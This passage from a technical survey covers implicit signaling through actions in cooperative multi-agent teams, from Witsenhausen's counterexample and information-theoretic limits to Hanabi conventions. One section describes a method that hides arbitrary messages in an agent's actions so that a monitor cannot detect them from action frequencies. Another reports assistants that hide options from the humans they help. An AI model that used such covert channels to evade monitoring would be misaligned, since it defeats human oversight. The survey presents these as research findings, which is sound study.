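Suppose the sender sets u₀ = λx, and let α = λ²σ² be the average square of its action. The receiver's best guess leaves an error of σ²/(α + 1), so the total loss is k₀α + σ²/(α + 1). With σ = 5 and k₀ = 1, the best value of α is 4, so the sender transmits 0.4x and the loss is 9, compared with 25 if the sender stayed at zero. The sender acts only to inform the receiver, and all five conditions hold. Once k₀ reaches 25, no slack remains and silence becomes optimal.

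The proof uses information theory. An action with average square α can carry at most ½ log(1 + α) units of information through this noise, and guessing x with mean squared error β requires at least ½ log(σ²/β) units. So β can't be smaller than σ²/(1 + α), and the linear rule achieves this minimum.

Bansal and Başar showed in 1987 that the same holds for any quadratic loss of this kind that does not multiply the two agents' decisions together. Witsenhausen's loss does multiply them. Başar writes it as k₀(u₀ − x)² + (u₁ − u₀)², where u₀ is the state after the sender has moved it and u₁ is the receiver's guess, and expanding the second square gives a term in u₀u₁. This term appears because the receiver has to guess the sender's action instead of x. The sender can make its action easier to guess by keeping it to a few widely spaced levels, but it has no such control over x. Without the product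 term, the team therefore gains nothing from a staircase code, though it may still have good reason to signal.

A product term does not always make the best rules nonlinear. Lu and Li found that linear rules are optimal in Witsenhausen's problem, which has a product term, when the penalty on correction is high enough. Başar notes that the best rules may still be nonlinear without a product term when x and the actions have several components.

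Başar also examined a version where the first agent is the second agent's opponent. The first agent is still penalized for moving the number away from x, but it now gains when the second agent guesses badly. The best rules for both are linear again, whatever the value of k₀. This makes sense because a linear rule keeps the number Gaussian, and so as hard to guess as its variance allows. Witsenhausen's staircase helps the first agent only when it benefits from good guesses.

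### When an adversary chooses the noise

In Witsenhausen's problem, linear rules are optimal under the worst-case standard, so staircase rules have no advantage over them. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, measured a pair of rules by the largest possible ratio of the team's loss to the squared size of the disturbances, as if an adversary chose the disturbances.

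Take any first rule, and say that it moves an initial state of 1 to s. The adversary picks that initial state and sets the noise to −s, so the second controller observes zero. It must then do nothing, since a controller that acted on a zero observation would create a loss even with no disturbance at all, and the ratio would be infinite. Whatever the rules are, then, the worst-case ratio is at least

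[k²(1 − s)² + s²] / [1/σ² + s²].

Rotkowitz shows that a linear pair achieves the smallest value this expression can take. No nonlinear pair can do better.

For the classic values k = 0.2 and σ = 5, the minimum is about 0.82, at s = 0.18. If the second controller saw nothing, the best choice would be s = 0.04, with a ratio of 0.96. The first controller therefore still takes account of what the second can see, and leaves more of the state for the second to remove. It gives up only the staircase, because an adversary can always choose noise that makes one step look like another. The third of the five conditions no longer holds reliably, because the receiver observes the effect of the action but can't count on reading the message.

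Gattami extended the result to larger teams with quadratic losses. He had to assume that the penalty on actions is large enough compared with their effect on other agents' observations, which limits the sender's slack. He calls the assumption mild.

### When waiting carries the message

An agent can also signal through when it acts. *Decentralized Detection with Signaling* (Nayyar and Teneketzis, 2010) studies two observers who must decide whether a hypothesis H is 0 or 1. At each step, an observer can announce 0 or 1 and stop, or stay silent and take another measurement. Each sees what the other announces. Whoever stops last makes the team's final decision; if they stop together, the second observer's announcement counts. Each step adds a penalty of K while both are active and a smaller penalty, k, while only one is.

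For a single observer, the best policy has two thresholds. The observer announces 1 when it thinks H = 0 is unlikely enough, announces 0 when it thinks H = 0 is likely enough, and keeps measuring in between. A policy of this form is also optimal for two observers who can't see each other's decisions, because that team is static, but it isn't always optimal when they can.

In Nayyar and Teneketzis's counterexample, the two values of H are equally likely, k is 1, K is between 1 and 2, and mistakes are penalized so heavily that the team must avoid them entirely. Observer 1 learns nothing until the third step, when it learns H for certain. Observer 2 learns H at the first step with probability r, and otherwise never learns anything. The team saves time if observer 2 can pass on what it knows. The table compares three rules for observer 2's first step, with costs for K = 1.5 and r = 0.5.

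| What observer 2 knows | Wait if unsure | Never wait | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is certainly 0 | Announce 0 | Announce 0 | Stay silent |
| Nothing | Stay silent | Announce 1 | Announce 0 |
| H is certainly 1 | Announce 1 | Announce 1 | Announce 1 |
| Expected cost | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.625 |

Under the best rule, silence means "H is certainly 0" and the announcement "0" means "I don't know". If observer 1 hears "0", it ignores the literal meaning and waits for its own measurement. If it hears nothing, it knows that H is 0 and stops at the next step.

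This odd-looking code makes sense because silence costs more than an announcement. It keeps both observers running, so the team should save it for a rare event. Observer 2 is certain that H = 0 with probability r/2 and knows nothing with probability 1 − r, so the swap saves money exactly when r is below 2/3. The observers have an explicit channel, but it has only two words and observer 2 has three possible messages. The fifth condition therefore still holds, and observer 2 uses timing to send the third message. Someone who read the announcements literally would misunderstand most of what observer 2 sent.

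Nayyar and Teneketzis also found that, while both observers are active and with the partner's policy fixed, an observer's best rule needs at most four thresholds instead of two. As its belief moves from one extreme to the other, the observer may wait, announce 1, wait, announce 0, and wait again. An observer can therefore have good reason to keep waiting even when it is almost certain.

### Assistants that hide things from the people they help

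In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share one objective, but only the human knows what it is. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether a perfectly loyal assistant would ever interfere with what the human sees when both see only part of the world. An action interferes if it leaves the human with less informative observations than another action that has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

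In their main example, a programmer lists the available versions of CUDA, a software toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Up to ten versions may appear, but only some work with the other software installed. Only the assistant knows which ones do. It can't send a message, but it can remove any versions from the list. It does best by removing the ones that won't work. The programmer then accepts the list as shown, picks a version and succeeds. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games like this one, every optimal pair of policies requires the assistant to interfere.

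All five conditions hold. The assistant has private information that the programmer could use, the programmer sees the list, removing entries does no harm, and there is no other channel. The theorems also cover cases where a condition fails. If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. The same is true if the assistant has a free channel wide enough for everything it knows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that the second result will help much in practice, because people need time to read messages and may misunderstand them.

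Hiding a version destroys information when each action is judged on its own. But a programmer who knows the assistant's policy learns from the shortened list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal policy pair that avoids interference in this second sense.

Hiding options can still lower the team's payoff when the human has private information too. In a simulation, the human chose among five products, each worth the sum of two attributes. The human saw one attribute of every product. The assistant saw the other attribute for some of them and could hide products. When the assistant saw no attributes, each additional product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it saw, the more hiding helped, up to the point where hiding wasted too much of what the human knew. This pattern comes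 from one simple game in which the simulated human followed a formula.

Emmons and colleagues found two other reasons for an assistant to interfere with what the human sees, besides conveying its own private information. The first is to learn the human's preferences, which are private information on the human's side. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers that both specialize in ordinary processors. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, the user's choice reveals a preference that the assistant will need later. This incentive remains if only the assistant can send messages, but disappears if the human can also report preferences. It would also disappear if the human used the choice between two ordinary machines as a code for the preference, though people are unlikely to do that.

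The other reason does not depend on private information. Suppose a person must choose between two command options. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better option. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two options seem close in value. With the full page, the person faces a choice between 1 and 0 half the time, and picks the wrong option in about 27 percent of those cases. With the summary, the better option has an expected value of 4, and the person picks the wrong option about 2 percent of the time. The average payoff is therefore higher with the summary (3.93) than with the full page (3.86).

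Private information therefore explains why an assistant might have to interfere when both sides follow the best joint policy. The other two incentives appear when the human can't or won't follow that policy. An assistant that shortens what its partner sees may be sending a message, asking a question, or making a decision easier.

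## How much information can actions carry, and at what cost to the task?

An agent can signal through its actions only if it has some freedom in choosing them, and information theory measures that freedom in bits. It gives an upper limit on how much a partner can learn from an action, and shows how sending more information reduces task performance once the sender has used up the choices that don't affect the task.

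### Entropy and the basic limit

Entropy measures uncertainty. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after someone sees Y. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty that seeing Y removes:

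I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2021) illustrates mutual information with umbrellas. Whether someone carries an umbrella reveals the weather completely if they check a perfect forecast and take one only when it will rain, but it reveals nothing about the weather if they don't mind getting wet.

Let M be the sender's private information, U its action, and K everything the receiver knew before seeing the action, including the sender's policy. The receiver then learns

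I(M; U | K) = H(U | K) − H(U | M, K) ≤ H(U | K).

The subtracted term is the variation in the action that is unrelated to M, and it can't be negative. The receiver therefore can't learn more bits than the entropy of the action given what it already knew. It learns exactly that many if M and K together determine the action. Over several steps, K grows to include the earlier actions, and the limits for each step add up. A noisy view of the action can only lower the total. In the one-bit example, a partner who misreads one timestamp in ten learns about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

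The limit on how much information an agent's actions can carry depends on how the agent behaves as well as on its options. An agent that always takes the same action conveys no information, even if it has a thousand to choose from.

### Free bits and costly bits

Suppose subagent A can carry out its cleaning steps in eight different orders, all of which produce the same file with the same effort, and B can read the order from the log. If any one of eight shops may have invented its figures, A can use the order to tell B which one did. This message carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits without affecting the task. A file with ten interchangeable columns can carry more, because its 3,628,800 possible column orders are enough for almost 22 bits.

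Now suppose A has eight more orders, each of which adds c to the computing bill. If A uses one of these costly orders in a share p of its tasks and picks evenly within each group of eight, its action has an entropy of 3 + H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The average added cost per task is pc.

| Bits per task | Average cost | Cost of the last quarter bit |
|---|---|---|
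| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.25 | 0.04c | 0.04c |
| 3.5 | 0.11c | 0.07c |
| 3.75 | 0.21c | 0.10c |
| 4 | 0.50c | 0.29c |

A sends a fraction of a bit per task by spreading one message over many tasks. The first quarter bit beyond what A can send by choosing among tied actions harms A's work only a little, because a rare action carries a lot of information each time A uses it. The last quarter bit does about seven times as much harm. Adding bits helps the team only while the next one improves B's work by more than it harms A's.

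Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, proved that the same pattern holds in a broad class of ongoing tasks. They studied Markov decision processes, which are tasks where each action earns a reward and affects the next state of the environment. The receiver sees only the states, so it has to infer the sender's actions from their effects. The most information the sender can convey per step, while keeping its average reward at or above a floor V, is

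C(V) = max I(U; S⁺ | S),

where S is the current state, S⁺ is the next one, and the maximum is over all policies that meet the floor. C(V) is a concave function, so each further bit costs at least as much reward as the one before.

Wu and colleagues also trained a system to send messages this way. In a small ball-catching game with 27 states and three actions, the average reward was 1.66 without messages. When the system sent one bit every five moves without error, the reward fell about 10 percent, to 1.5. Allowing one wrong bit in 10,000 raised it to 1.6. In this version of the game, the receiver could infer every action from the change of state. When the environment included randomness, the system had to send fewer bits to be equally reliable.

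### A guessing game with no other channel

These examples show how much sending a message hurts task performance, but not how much the message helps the team. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernández and Neyman, 2006) analyzes repeated games in which a better-informed player can inform a partner during play. One of its games shows both effects.

A fair coin produces a long sequence of bits. Alice knows the whole sequence in advance, and Bob knows none of it. In each round, both guess the next bit at the same time, and they score a point only if both are right. Both then see the bit and each other's guess. They can agree on a plan beforehand, but once play begins, Alice can inform Bob only through her guesses.

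If Alice always guesses correctly, her guesses tell Bob nothing about the future, and they win half the rounds. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes two simple codes that do better. In one, Alice uses every other guess to tell Bob a later bit. They always win the rounds she has announced and win a quarter of the others, so on average they win 5/8 of all rounds.

The other code works in blocks of three. Alice has already told Bob the majority bit of the block, so he guesses it in all three rounds. If the block is 1, 1, 0, Bob will be wrong in the third round whatever Alice does, so she uses that round to announce the majority bit of the next block. She has to risk a winnable round only when all three bits are the same. With this code, Alice and Bob win 17/24 of the rounds, or about 0.708.

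Longer codes do better still, up to a limit that depends on how much information the game can record. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, give a short proof. Write X for the coin's bit, a for Alice's guess and b for Bob's. Each flip adds one bit of entropy to the record of the game. Alice's guesses add none, because they follow from the flips and the plan. The flips and her guesses together therefore contain one bit per round. Bob bases his guess on earlier rounds, so the new information in each round is at most H(X, a | b). This gives

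H(X, a | b) ≥ 1.

For a given guess by Bob, there are four possible combinations of the coin's bit and Alice's guess. One wins and three lose. If the team wins a share v of the rounds, the entropy is greatest when the three losing combinations are equally likely, and it then equals H(v) + (1 − v) log₂ 3. So the team can reach v only if

H(v) + (1 − v) log₂ 3 ≥ 1.

The left side falls as v rises above 1/4, so the best success rate is the one that makes the two sides equal. Finch gives the solution as v = 0.8107. At that value, the two terms on the left are about 0.700 and 0.300, which add up to 1 as required. (Cuff and Zhao quote .82, which is slightly too high.)

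The limit also shows why the team can't win every round. To win every round, Bob would have to predict every flip from earlier rounds, and Alice's guesses would always match his. The record of those rounds then couldn't carry the new bit of information that each flip brings.

The team can get as close to 0.8107 as it likes by playing in long blocks. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a list of guess sequences for Bob. During each block, Alice picks a sequence that matches most of the next block's bits and uses her guesses to tell Bob which one it is. At the limit, the rounds divide as follows.

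| Bob's guess | Alice's guess | Share of rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 81.1% | Win |
| Right | Wrong | 6.3% | Alice gives up a win |
| Wrong | Right | 6.3% | Lost whatever Alice does |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.3% | Lost whatever Alice does |

Alice deliberately loses about one round in sixteen, which lets Bob guess right 87.4 percent of the time instead of 50. To guess this well, he needs about 0.453 bits per round from her. Sending about 0.126 of those bits doesn't reduce the team's wins, because Alice sends them in rounds that Bob will lose anyway. She sends the other 0.327 in rounds the team could have won, where she guesses wrong about 7 percent of the time.

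The pair would win every time if they had an explicit channel that carried one free bit per round. Signaling through guesses alone therefore achieves about 62 percent of the possible improvement over 0.5.

Cuff and Zhao also found that the pair can approach 0.8107 even if Bob sees only Alice's guesses and not the past bits. This requires better codes than Finch's three-round code, which would fail because Bob needs the past bits to work out which of Alice's guesses was the message.

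### The general rule for two-agent teams

The same argument covers any repeated task in which one agent knows a changing state and the other learns about it only from the first agent's actions. In Larrousse, Agrawal and Lasaulce (2014), in *Implicit Coordination in Two-Agent Team Problems; Application to Distributed Power Allocation*, the state X₀ is drawn afresh at each step, the informed agent takes action X₁ and the uninformed agent takes action X₂. The team can achieve a given pattern of behavior in the long run only if

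I(X₀; X₂) ≤ H(X₁ | X₀, X₂).

The left side is how much information about the state the uninformed agent's actions reflect. The right side is how much the informed agent's actions can still vary once the state and its partner's action are fixed. In the guessing game, both sides equal 0.453 bits at the best success rate. In a task with enough equally good actions, the informed agent can meet the condition without giving up any payoff.

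Larrousse and colleagues proved that when every combination of state and actions has a different payoff, the best policy meets the condition with equality. If it left any slack, the informed agent would be varying its actions in ways that lower the team's payoff without telling its partner anything useful.

They applied the rule to two radio transmitters that share two frequency bands, one of them protected from interference. One transmitter knows the quality of every link in advance, and the other sees only how the first divides its power. In simulations, the best policy achieved a total data rate up to 40 percent higher than a policy in which both transmitters always split their power evenly. This figure overstates the value of signaling because the even split ignores everything known about the links. Without signaling, the informed transmitter could still do better by using what it knows,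 and both could favor whichever band is usually better. A comparison with the best policy that doesn't signal would isolate the gain from signaling. Signaling has a clearer effect on the choice of actions. At low power, both transmitters mostly use the protected band, but the informed one uses it less often because it has to vary its choices enough to carry information.

When the uninformed agent sees only a noisy version Y of its partner's action, the right side of the condition becomes I(X₁; Y | X₀, X₂), the information about the action that remains despite the noise. *Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control* (Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch, 2015) proved that this limit is exact, except in a borderline case, if the uninformed agent also learns past states.

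These results assume that the informed agent knows all future states, so they are upper limits for agents that know less of the future. An agent that knows only the next state can still use a simple code. In Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch's example, the informed transmitter uses high or low power in odd time slots to show which user the channel will favor in the next slot. Both transmitters then use that information in the even slots.

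*Implicit coordination in two-agent team problems* extends the approach to continuous actions and applies it to Witsenhausen's cost function. The informed agent again knows the whole sequence of states, and its partner sees only noisy versions of earlier actions. The informed agent must therefore balance the current payoff against telling its partner about future states. In Witsenhausen's original problem, the second controller responds to the same correction that carries the signal, and there is no later round in which to use the information. The paper's numerical results cover two classes of suboptimal strategies, so they don't settle the original problem.

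### Messages unrelated to the task

In all these team problems, the sender conveys something the team needs for its task. Ranade and Sahai's *Implicit Communication in Multiple-Access Settings* calls such communication implicit because the messages arise within the system rather than being specified from outside. Sokota and colleagues instead gave the sender an arbitrary message and an unrelated task, and asked how much of the message a partner could recover from the full record of states and actions.

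Their smallest example works like the one-bit example. The sender loses 1 unit of reward when it sends one of two equally likely messages, so signaling is better when the bonus for a correct guess is greater than 1.

For larger tasks, Sokota and colleagues start with a policy that earns a high reward but varies its actions where this barely lowers the reward. The message then determines which of those actions the sender takes. Averaged over all possible messages, the sender takes each action as often as it did before, so its expected reward doesn't change. This also means that a monitor can't detect a message from the overall frequency of the sender's actions.

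In one test on a four-by-four grid, the sender earned the full reward for reaching the opposite corner within eight moves, which it could do by more than 300 routes. With 128 possible messages, or 7 bits, the method was optimal or nearly optimal at both the task and sending the message. In two larger tests, the sender balanced a pole on a moving cart or played the video game Pong, and its moves encoded a black-and-white image of 256 or 484 pixels. The receiver recovered the image perfectly while the sender earned the maximum score.

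When the environment sometimes replaced the sender's action with a random one, either the message or the task score suffered. In the pole-balancing task, the score stayed at its maximum but the transmitted image contained errors. In Pong, the image arrived intact but the sender lost points, though it still won about 80 percent of its games when 5 percent of its actions were replaced.

The guarantee that messages don't reduce reward is relative to the varied policy the sender started from, which may earn less than the best policy. In Pong and pole balancing, either move will often do, so varying the actions sacrificed little or no reward. In a task where this is rarely true, the sender would have to give up reward to vary its actions before it could send anything.

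## How could agents arrive at a code nobody gave them?

Researchers designed most of the codes described so far and gave the agents the rules for encoding and decoding. Without that help, agents can compute a code from what they all know, or find one by trial and error and keep it because it improves their results. Either method can fail, so a team may never use the best code available to it.

### Planning through an imaginary coordinator

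The imaginary coordinator that Nayyar and colleagues introduced turns the search for a code into a planning problem with a single decision maker. The plan unfolds in steps:

1. The coordinator picks a rule for each agent, based on the common information.
2. Each agent applies its rule to what it privately knows and acts.
3. Anything the agents then share, such as an action they can all see, joins the common information. The coordinator uses it to update its belief about the world and about what each agent knows.
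4. The coordinator picks new rules based on that belief, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

Because the coordinator acts alone and forgets nothing, it can plan backward from the last step. For each belief π at step t, it looks for the rules γ that achieve

V_t(π) = min over γ of E[ℓ + V_{t+1}(π′)],

where ℓ is the loss at this step and π′ is the updated belief. Signaling enters through π′. A rule that makes A run a second pass only on bad files adds the cost of the pass to ℓ, but it leaves a sharper belief for the next step, and V_{t+1} includes the benefit.

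Mahajan and Mannan point out that each agent can do the coordinator's calculation itself, because the calculation requires only information that all the agents share. The agents then all get the same rules, as long as they break ties between equally good codes in the same way.

Common information also shortens the search. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, two agents both see one shared bit, and each also sees one private bit and chooses between two actions. There are 256 pairs of complete strategies. The coordinator can treat each value of the shared bit separately, with 16 pairs of rules for each, so it has only 32 pairs to check.

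A small card game shows how the belief changes. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018), two players each get a private card, 1 or 2, with equal probability. Player 1 takes one of three actions, and player 2 sees it before choosing its own. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) uses the same game and points out that the players always earn 8 if both choose action 2. If player 1 reveals its card through its action, they can earn 10 on every deal.

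Suppose the coordinator tells player 1 to take action 3 with card 1 and action 1 with card 2. Everyone then sees action 3. By Bayes' rule,

P(card 1 | action 3) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

If the rule had been "take action 3 whatever the card", both likelihoods would be 1 and the belief would stay at ½. What the action reveals therefore depends on what player 1 would have done with the other card.

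### How hard it is to find the best plan

The coordinator has to choose a whole policy for each agent instead of a single action, and the number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of steps. Suppose each agent sees one new bit per step and has two actions. Its policy assigns an action to every history of bits it might see. Over three steps there are 14 such histories, which gives about 268 million pairs of policies for two agents. Over five steps there are 62 histories and about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs.

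In 1986, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that a discretized version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete. No one knows an efficient method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In their 2011 paper *The role of common “context” in signaling*, Grover and Langbort conclude that even if a team has only one best plan, its members may be unable to agree on it by each working it out, because the calculation can be too hard.

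Planning over several steps is harder still. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares teams with single agents on tasks of limited length. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) adds a case where no agent can affect another's part of the world or what another observes.

| Who acts, and what they see | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
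|---|---|
| One agent that sees the whole state | P-complete |
| One agent that sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents that each see something different | NEXP-complete |
| Agents that can't affect each other's states or observations, and together see the whole state | NP-complete |

Problems in the first row have efficient solutions, those in the second probably don't, and those in the third certainly don't. Bernstein and colleagues add that any exact method for the third row most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

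Their proof uses a puzzle in which tiles on a huge grid must match their neighbors. Each of two agents sees a random position on the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both follow the same correct tiling of the entire grid. They can't signal, because they have no real choice of action until the end. The problem is hard because their two policies must fit together for everything the agents might see. In the last row of the table, an agent can act on its current local state instead of its whole history, so its policy is much shorter.

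These results concern finding an exactly optimal plan in the worst case. A team can benefit from a code that is good but not optimal, and many tasks are easier than the worst case.

### Why trial and error can stall

In self-play, agents practice with each other and training strengthens whatever raises their score. The one-bit example shows how a code can grow this way or fail to. Let A run the second pass with probability p₁ when the figures are bad and p₀ when they are sound. Let d be how much more likely B is to guess "bad" after seeing the pass than after not seeing it. The team's expected payoff is then

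½ + (p₁ − p₀)d/2 − c(p₀ + p₁)/2.

Suppose the pass is free (c = 0). If A happens to run it slightly more often on bad files, B gains by responding to the pass, which gives A a reason to run it on bad files even more often. The pair ends up with one of the two codes, and which one depends on chance.

If c is 0.2, A gains from running the pass on bad files only when d exceeds 0.2. The opposite code has the same threshold. Below it, A learns to stop running the pass, and B has nothing to respond to. The pair stops signaling, and neither agent can improve the outcome alone. Learners therefore find signals that take no extra effort much more easily than signals that do, even when the extra effort would be well worth it.

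Random exploration can get learners out of such a trap, but it also makes their actions less informative. In the card game, suppose player 1 takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows its rule. Action 3 then no longer proves that player 1 holds card 1. The probability that it does is 97 percent when ε is 0.1, 89 percent when ε is 0.3, and 50 percent when player 1 always acts at random.

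Foerster and colleagues dealt with this by exploring whole rules instead of single actions. Their agents share a random seed, so each knows which rule its partner is trying and can interpret the action exactly. Hu and Foerster found a simpler solution. During training, each agent also shows its partner the action it would have taken without exploring. The agents stop exploring after training, so they no longer need the extra information. This method raised the average score in the card game from about 9.5 to 9.97. Many of the ordinary learners must also have found a code, since their average was well above 8. Both methods require the agents to train together.

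### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi tests the same ability on a much larger scale. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to build one pile per color in ascending order. They see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to give a hint. A hint names a color or number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand, so it is an explicit but narrow channel. Three wrong plays end the game, and a perfect score is 25.

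Two players can start with any of about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, far too many for exact planning. The Bayesian Action Decoder, which Foerster and colleagues built in 2018, therefore approximates the coordinator's belief by treating the cards as nearly independent and checking a few thousand sampled hands. It averaged 24.17 points with two players and got a perfect score in 58.6 percent of games. The best earlier hand-written program, FireFlower, averaged 23.37.

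When Foerster and colleagues looked through the games, they found that the agents had developed a code. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner next played its newest card more than 80 percent of the time. Players usually know least about their newest card, so this was a valuable use of a hint. The agents also sometimes tried to play a card that didn't fit, in order to inform their partner. Roughly 40 percent of the information about hidden cards came from conventions rather than from literal hints and card counting.

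Foerster and colleagues found some of the play hard to follow, although training had rewarded only the score.

Hu and Foerster later compared several learning agents under a stricter rule, under which a team scores zero if it makes three wrong plays. Each agent's score is the average for its best training run.

| Agent | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| Actor-critic agent | 22.73 | 16.80 |
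| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.92 | Not reported |
| Ordinary Q-learning with memory | 23.97 | 21.29 |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.01 | 23.01 |

With two players, ordinary Q-learning did as well as the methods built for communication, though the Bayesian Action Decoder had trained under the more lenient rule, which may have lowered its score. The communication methods made a clear difference only in larger teams.

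People have also written codes for Hanabi in which each hint informs every other player at once. These codes earn nearly perfect scores with three to five players, and the agents that learned through self-play never matched them. Hu and Foerster suggest that their method may fall short because it doesn't deliberately explore different conventions.

### Rewarding influence directly

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave agents a bonus for influencing what other agents did. They calculated it by comparing another agent's probabilities for its next action with the average of those probabilities across the actions the first agent could have taken instead. On average, the bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so it directly rewards actions that others respond to.

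In a game called Cleanup, agents collect apples and clean a river. Most of them wandered about while waiting for apples to appear, but one agent with the bonus learned to move only when it was going after an apple. When it moved toward an apple that a second agent couldn't see, the second agent changed its plans. An agent at the river could infer from its stillness that no apples had appeared. Its movement had become a one-bit code for whether there were apples. Jaques and colleagues observed something similar in a second game, Harvest.

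In both games, groups with the bonus eventually collected more than groups whose agents could see each other's actions but received no bonus. The researchers found the code in a few recorded games they examined, so it is unclear how often such codes appear. The agents also weren't a team in the sense used here, because each had its own reward and earned the bonus for influencing others, whether or not that helped them. The experiment shows that ordinary movement can become a code when agents are rewarded for influence. Hanabi is better evidence that a shared score is enough to produce one.

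### What happens when the partner changes

Two agents trained together through self-play develop matching habits. A different training run may produce a different code that works just as well. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) attributes the high Hanabi scores of self-play agents to their shared training and notes that these agents struggle with unfamiliar partners.

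Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found a way to detect when Hanabi players convey more than their hints literally mean. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. If eight unseen cards fit the hints and three of them are playable, the chance of failure is 5/8. They subtracted the actual failure rate from the average of these predictions. Over many games, this gap should be zero if the deck is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only the record of the game. In two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

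Researchers applied the measure to five levels of agents trained with Off-Belief Learning. The first level learns to read past actions almost literally, and each higher level learns to interpret actions as if the level below had taken them.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
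| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier from the hints alone, yet they failed less often than first-level agents. Their partners' choices must have conveyed information about the hidden cards beyond the literal content of the hints. The gap between apparent risk and actual failures doesn't measure how much information the choices conveyed, and it can arise without an elaborate code, for example when a partner simply prefers to hint at playable cards. The human pairs also had help, because the community on the website where they played publishes its conventions.

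People's results depended heavily on their partner. They took similar literal risks with three AI partners, but their plays failed 14.4 percent of the time with one that reasoned about intentions and 34.4 percent with one that didn't. When Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with both, the gap between literal risk and actual failure was also larger with the partner that reasoned about intentions.

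As in the one-bit example, a mismatch can be worse than having no code. When people paired with AI agents played a card that no hint had pointed to, the play failed 84.3 percent of the time, against a literal prediction of 72.2 percent. In human pairs, such plays failed only 22.3 percent of the time, against a prediction of 68.5 percent. People may have read meaning into the AI agents' behavior that wasn't there, though the measure can't prove this. Similarly, when a level 1 agent played with a level 5 partner, its plays of unhinted cards failed 19.5 percentage points more often than predicted, perhaps because the partner would have hinted at those cards if they had been playable.

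General-purpose language models, which lack this joint practice, have scored lower. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, the best of which averaged about 15 to 18 points, though newer models have since replaced them. When two different models played together, their score fell between the scores each earned with copies of itself.

### A shared code with different coordinates

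Partners can share a code and still misunderstand each other. In their 2011 paper, Grover and Langbort studied a version of Witsenhausen's problem in which the two controllers agree on the levels to use but measure position from different zero points. The zero points can differ by up to *a* in either direction, and neither controller knows the difference. The noise is at most 1, and the team judges a plan by its worst case.

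If the first controller does nothing and the second simply trusts its reading, the cost is at most 1. To signal reliably, the first controller must space its levels 2(1 + a) apart. The cost is then at most

k²(1 + a)² + a².

With k = 0.2, this is 0.04 when the zero points coincide and 0.34 when a is 0.5. Signaling remains better until a reaches about 0.92. Once a exceeds 1, doing nothing is the best plan, however well the controllers know the code. In the worst case, the noise exactly hides the difference between the zero points, so the second controller can't correct for it.

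Repetition solves the problem if the controllers learn the cost after each round. In the first round, the first controller moves the state to the nearest of several levels spaced 4 apart, and the second controller rounds its reading down to one of its own levels. Because it always rounds down, the error always has the same sign, so the first controller can work out from the cost how far to shift its levels. The controllers' zero points still differ, but their levels now line up, and signaling works as well as it would with perfect alignment.

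The first round can cost up to 16 plus 4k². Every later round costs at most 4k², or 0.16 when k = 0.2, compared with up to 1 without signaling. By these bounds, signaling has the lower total cost from the twentieth round on. If the partner changes more often than every twenty rounds, learning to signal to it may never reduce the total cost.

The controllers exchange no messages about their coordinates. They need only an accurate report of a shared cost and a partner whose zero point stays fixed. For controllers that receive no such report, Grover and Langbort expect that with random noise and widely spaced levels, repeated observations could reduce the misalignment enough for signaling to help, but never remove it completely.

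## Do language-model agents signal this way?

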